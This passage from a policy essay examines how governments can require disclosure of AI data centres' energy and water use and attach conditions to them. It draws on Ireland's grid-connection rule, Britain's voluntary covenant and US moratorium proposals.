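Companies mainly object that the figures are commercially sensitive. This objection has some merit for the energy used by models. Outsiders can estimate a model's energy use from the amount of computing that went into it, so a rival could work backwards from a published energy figure to learn roughly how much computing a new model took. Water use is a much poorer guide to computing because it depends so heavily on the cooling system and the weather. Secrecy is therefore hardest to justify for water use, which is the figure a data centre's neighbours most need.

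Microsoft has also weakened the objection by including water and power figures for individual data centre locations in its 2026 environmental report, a little over two years after it asked the Commission to treat such figures as confidential. Luccioni and colleagues add that food companies list their ingredients and still compete. Because a list of ingredients does not reveal the recipe, the comparison supports a limited disclosure rule better than a sweeping one.

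A second objection is that detailed reporting is impractical. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, tested this by producing a detailed report for Olmo 3, a family of openly released language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They measured the power drawn by each chip more than once a second. They multiplied the result by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, and by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 to account for cooling and the building's other power use. The data centre's operator and its power supplier provided the efficiency, carbon and water figures.

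Developing the models took about 12.3 million kilowatt-hours and 15.9 million litres of water, and emitted about 4,250 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The data centre evaporated no water for cooling, so nearly all the water use occurred at power plants. Experiments, failed runs and other development work accounted for 82% of the computing time, not counting the production of artificial training data, so reporting only the final training runs would have understated the total about fivefold. The Transparency Index covers energy, carbon and water only for the final run, so a company could disclose all three figures and still omit most of the energy, emissions and water involved in development.

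The larger Olmo 3 model comes in a standard version and a "reasoning" version, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The breakdown also showed that the reasoning version used 17 times as much energy as the standard version in the last phase of training, a difference that a single total would have hidden. This was mostly because the reasoning version had to generate huge numbers of long practice answers.

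Morrison and colleagues concluded that detailed reporting is feasible, and their case is convincing for model development. But the Allen Institute gives its models away, so it had fewer secrets to protect than OpenAI or Google. A company that runs many products on the same chips also has to decide how to divide the electricity among them. Such companies have far more staff and money, though, and Google has already estimated the energy a median prompt uses.

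Companies use different methods, which makes them hard to compare, but this is a better argument for a common standard than for having no rule. Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that she would like to see a common standard. It would have to settle contentious questions, such as whether a company can lower its reported emissions by buying renewable energy certificates. Luccioni and colleagues want companies to use the emissions of the local grid instead.

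The technology industry has made similar complaints about European plans to rate data centres. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called performance standards premature and warned that water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse depend on one another. Peters (2026), writing for the trade association CCIA, objected to the scheme itself in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. Separate grades for energy and water partly address the engineering complaint, because both effects would be visible at a site that saves water by using more electricity. The geographic complaint is stronger, because the draft's water grade treats a litre used in rainy Ireland the same as a litre used in southern Spain.

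Some evidence supports the objection that disclosure alone changes little. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already report their emissions and water use, and Axios found that both were still rising in the companies' latest reports. Investors have also lost interest. Raimonde and Maxwell reported that SpaceX, which owns xAI, said very little about the environment when it went public in 2026 and seemed to suffer no harm from it. Emissions and water use might have risen faster without reporting, but company totals cannot show that.

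Disclosure probably has more effect when someone with power over a company uses the figures. Linklaters expects public buyers and lenders to take the EU labels into account. The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The Commission will need reliable figures from operators to judge what minimum is realistic.

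## Attaching public conditions to data centres

Besides compelling disclosure, Mazzucato wants governments to steer AI towards green and public goals, mainly by attaching conditions to public support. A data centre developer may need planning permission, a tax break or an electricity grid connection, and the connection is often the hardest to get. In Britain it can take years, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres* (Clark, 2026), so a government that can shorten the wait has something valuable to offer.

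### What governments can ask in return

The AI Now Institute is an American research group critical of large technology companies. In the AI Now Institute's *Conditions*, it proposes terms for data centres that receive federal money, tax breaks or fast-track permits. Each one would have to:

- pay the full cost of its power supply, including new transmission lines
- match its electricity use with new, local renewable power in every hour of the year
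- run without oil, gas, nuclear power or diesel generators
- report its water and energy use every month

Monthly reports would reveal seasonal peaks that don't appear in the EU's annual totals. The government would check job claims against wage records and cost claims against audited utility bills. A company that broke the terms would automatically repay part of its support. Repeated breaches would end the support and bar the company from getting more.

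The institute wants binding penalties because of its experience with the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. Many of the law's conditions had no legal force, and officials rolled them back while implementing it.

Developers will accept conditions only if the support is worth more than the cost of meeting them. Few would probably accept these, because running on renewable power in every hour, with no nuclear power or diesel backup, would require a great deal of storage. The institute may not mind if developers refuse, since it would rather end federal subsidies for AI companies and keep data centres off public land.

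If Congress did allow data centres on federal land, the institute would have public research institutions own and run them, and would ban their use for weapons research, fossil-fuel extraction or immigration enforcement. The ban comes close to Mazzucato's idea of judging resource use by its purpose. Most other conditions govern how a data centre gets its power and water, regardless of what its computers are used for.

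Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy made a milder proposal for Britain. They want the government to make AI research funding and data centre operations conditional on the use of clean power, and they want Ofgem, the energy regulator, to set strict efficiency targets. The rules on operations would matter more than the funding condition, because the largest companies can pay for their own research.

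### Ireland's rule for grid connections

Ireland has adopted binding conditions, and had unusually strong reasons to. Data centres' share of its electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). *How we all pay for Big Tech* (Fearon, Bresnihan and Brodie, 2026) puts the share at 23% in 2025.

In November 2021 the CRU told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if doing so suited the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said it opposed a moratorium, but its criteria were strict enough to amount to one, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. In December 2025 the regulator introduced new conditions that depend on the size of the connection. Another law firm summarised them in Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*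 (2026):

| Maximum draw from the grid | Generation or storage | Renewable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA (roughly 1 megawatt) | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 to under 10 MVA | On-site generation to match the maximum draw | 80% of annual use |
| 10 MVA or more | Generation or storage that can supply power on demand, on site or close by on the network, to match the maximum draw | 80% of annual use |

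A data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts would need enough generators or batteries to match that load. It would also use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, and its owner would have to secure about 700 million of those from additional wind or solar projects in Ireland. Projects that have had contracts under the state's renewable support schemes do not count, so a company cannot claim credit for wind farms the public has already backed. Developers must show a credible plan when they apply and have six years from the day the site receives power to comply fully.

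The requirement for generation or storage is easier to enforce than the one for renewables, because a large site cannot start up, or reach full power, until its generation or storage is ready. The renewable target falls due years after the site has opened. Companies report their progress to the grid operators, who can respond to a breach by lowering the maximum power a site may draw or by making its connection "non-firm", which allows them to interrupt it when the grid is under strain. Matheson expects any such penalty to be temporary. These penalties are a serious threat to a business that sells round-the-clock service, but an operator might hesitate to impose them on a site that runs payment systems or holds hospital records.

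The rule's main weakness is that it covers only applications made since 12 December 2025. Based on connections already under contract, the national grid operator, EirGrid, forecasts that data centres' electricity use will rise from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034. The new conditions do not apply to this increase of more than half. They also do not limit water use.

Environmental groups object that the rule will increase the use of gas. The remaining 20% of the power can come from gas or diesel turbines, the public broadcaster RTÉ reported. Three groups sued the CRU, arguing that its rule would lock the country into expensive fossil gas, according to ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026). The High Court began hearing the case in November 2026, and the CRU's lawyers denied that it had breached climate law and said its primary role was to keep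 the electricity supply secure, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

The groups' concern is reasonable, because one requirement funds wind and solar farms, but the other calls for plants that can run on demand, and in Ireland those still mostly burn gas.

### What Ireland gets from its data centres

How much a government can safely ask of data centre developers depends partly on what it would lose if they withdrew. *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a KPMG report commissioned by the Irish government, estimates that building and running data centres supported €2.2 billion of economic output and about 19,500 jobs in 2024. It also estimates that data centres "underpin" €104 billion of output and 876,000 jobs, or 32% of national employment, but those figures count the six sectors that depend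 on data centres most.

The larger figures are a poor guide to policy because they count the people who work in industries that rely on data centres, not those who would lose their jobs if a company built its next one in another country. KPMG itself says that some smaller data centres need to be in Ireland, for purposes such as payments and emergency systems. By its count, sites below the giant "hyperscale" class provide only 180 of the country's 1,543 megawatts of computing capacity, about 12%. It argues that the giant sites help to attract and keep foreign technology companies. That is plausible but much harder to measure, and KPMG acknowledges that it did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis, as The Irish Times (2026) pointed out in an editorial.

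In a working paper for Maynooth University, Fearon and colleagues call KPMG's method flawed. They count about 3,300 direct permanent jobs in data centres, or 144 for each 1% of national electricity demand, compared with 17,500 in the health sector. KPMG's count of about 8,500 jobs in operations is higher, probably because it includes suppliers.

Some of the Maynooth comparisons are unfair too. Any highly automated industry looks wasteful when judged by jobs per unit of electricity. The researchers estimate the data centres' water footprint at 46 billion litres in 2025, as much as 340,600 homes use directly. The data centre figure includes off-site water, but the figure for homes leaves out the water used to generate their electricity. The researchers also calculate that the money invested in data centres from 2019 to 2024 could have built nearly 50,000 homes. Foreign technology companies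 were unlikely to have spent it on Irish housing, though the projects did compete with housing for builders.

Even on KPMG's figures, building and running data centres provided only about 0.7% of Irish jobs in 2024, more than half of them in construction. The sector used 22% of the country's electricity that year. Ireland therefore has good reason to ask for something in return, whichever document is more accurate.

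### Britain's voluntary covenant

British data centres use only about 2.5% of the country's electricity, but the government wants far more data centres. It estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. The country's data centres of all kinds now have about 2 gigawatts. The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, where developers get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. In an earlier policy paper, it promised to cut the wait for power by up to five years and to save a 500-megawatt site up to £80 million a year, or about 1.8 pence per kilowatt-hour if the site ran at full load all year.

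In October 2026 the government added a set of voluntary conditions, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). "Strategic" data centres get help connecting to the grid faster if they pass its five tests, which cover energy bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and national security. Clark reports that "exceptionally strategic" ones will also be able to run on-site generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait to be connected.

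The environmental test requires new sites to have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower. This is not very demanding, since Microsoft's American data centres already averaged 1.17 in the figures used for the GPT-3 estimate. Developers should also minimise their use of public water, for instance with closed-loop cooling, but the test sets no limit in litres. They must publish annual reports on energy and water use. If these cover each site separately, residents will learn more than the public can from the EU's database, but annual figures won't show how much water a site uses in its driest month.

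Developers of strategic data centres must also agree a Local Benefit Plan, which commits them to spending on local priorities such as parks and transport. This partly meets Mazzucato's demand for shared rewards. But the amount they spend depends on the size of the development, so the community would gain nothing extra if the site were unusually profitable.

A developer that fails the tests does not get the extra help, which gives the government some leverage at the start. It has less once the site is connected, and the environmental test sets no penalty for missing a target later. The Scottish campaigner Kat Jones called the covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026). The covenant's most generous reward also allows some developers to burn gas, which works against its environmental aims.

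### Objections to conditions

Companies may respond to conditions by building elsewhere. KPMG warned that Ireland could lose up to 94,000 jobs if it limited data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs'*. That is nearly five times the number of jobs in building and running data centres, so most of the loss would have to come from other businesses that leave or hold back investment.

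The industry's reaction to the Irish rule suggests that developers can accept fairly strict terms in return for a grid connection. The Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables* reports that Digital Infrastructure Ireland, a trade body, welcomed the rule and hoped it would end four years of near-moratorium. By October 2026 the industry was complaining about slow grid connections, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026). Modest conditions may also matter less to developers than other costs. Clark cites a Social Market Foundation finding that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and a developer willing to pay that is unlikely to leave because it has to report its water use each year.

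Companies are more likely to move a data centre abroad when the conditions are expensive and the site is large and can serve customers from almost anywhere. If the site moved to a country with dirtier electricity, worldwide emissions could rise, even though the first country would save power and water.

Officials may also choose poor conditions or let companies write them, as Luigi Zingales fears. Britain's Climate Change Agreements give industries a discount on an energy tax in return for meeting efficiency targets. The target for data centres is a 14.5% improvement between 2022 and 2030, a figure the industry's trade body proposed, according to techUK's *Data Centres Climate Change Agreement Target Periods 7* (2025). The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption found that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations in ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026.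 The blogger EuropeanPowell, who advised on the group's report, adds in *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) that the £20 billion of investment announced for one growth zone was an estimate and not a commitment.

In Ireland, officials asked for changes to KPMG's draft report on data centres. The final version differed in many places, including on how to address public concern about electricity and water use. The enterprise minister, Peter Burke, said his department had only held KPMG to its terms of reference, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing underhanded’ in department’s changes to data centre report, says Burke* (2026).

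This strengthens the case for general rules over individual deals, though it doesn't prove that officials made bad decisions, and an industry's proposal can be reasonable. Ireland applies the same generation and renewable requirements to every new site of a given size, whereas the British government has to decide which projects are "strategic". Independent checks like those the AI Now Institute proposes would help officials enforce the terms, but would not stop companies from weakening them beforehand.

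Higher prices could achieve some of the same aims with less judgement by officials. If companies paid the full cost of the water and grid capacity they used, they would have a reason to save both, and nobody in government would need to decide which uses of AI deserved them. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on grid connections, proposed a commitment fee to deter speculative data centre projects. Ireland plans to offer data centres cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). It needs that flexibility because 17 planned sites would use as much gas as 2.6 million homes, more homes than the country has.

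Prices work less well when a resource is scarce. A rich company may pay a higher water charge and keep pumping through a drought, so a town may still need a limit. Efficiency targets do not cap total use either, and AI use has so far grown faster than efficiency. Governments can combine all of these tools. The British covenant already expects data centres to pay their fair share of energy costs.

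### Moratoriums

In 2026 some American politicians tried to pause the building of new data centres. A proposal in Maine would pause projects over 20 megawatts while officials study their effects, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale sites. Her order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year while the state writes new rules, and she also plans to seek repeal of sales tax exemptions for massive data centres, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Some legislators want to go further, and by early December a bill with strict permanent rules was on its way to Hochul, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

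Fearon and colleagues want a data-centre moratorium in Ireland. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has refused to back one in the UK, according to *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026). In her August 2026 interview, Mazzucato called for governments to direct the growth of data centres, which is closer to attaching conditions than to stopping construction.

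A moratorium is simpler to enforce than a list of conditions, and it gives a state time to write rules before it loses its bargaining power. But it stops well-designed projects along with wasteful ones, and a project that never goes ahead can't pay for wind farms or local parks. Business groups also warned that New York's pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

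Conditions can also follow a moratorium. Ireland's years of near-moratorium probably made developers more willing to accept the 2025 terms, and New York is using its pause to draft its own terms. Neither approach does much about connections that a grid operator has already promised. In Ireland, those connections are enough to bring data centres to a forecast 31% of electricity demand by 2034.
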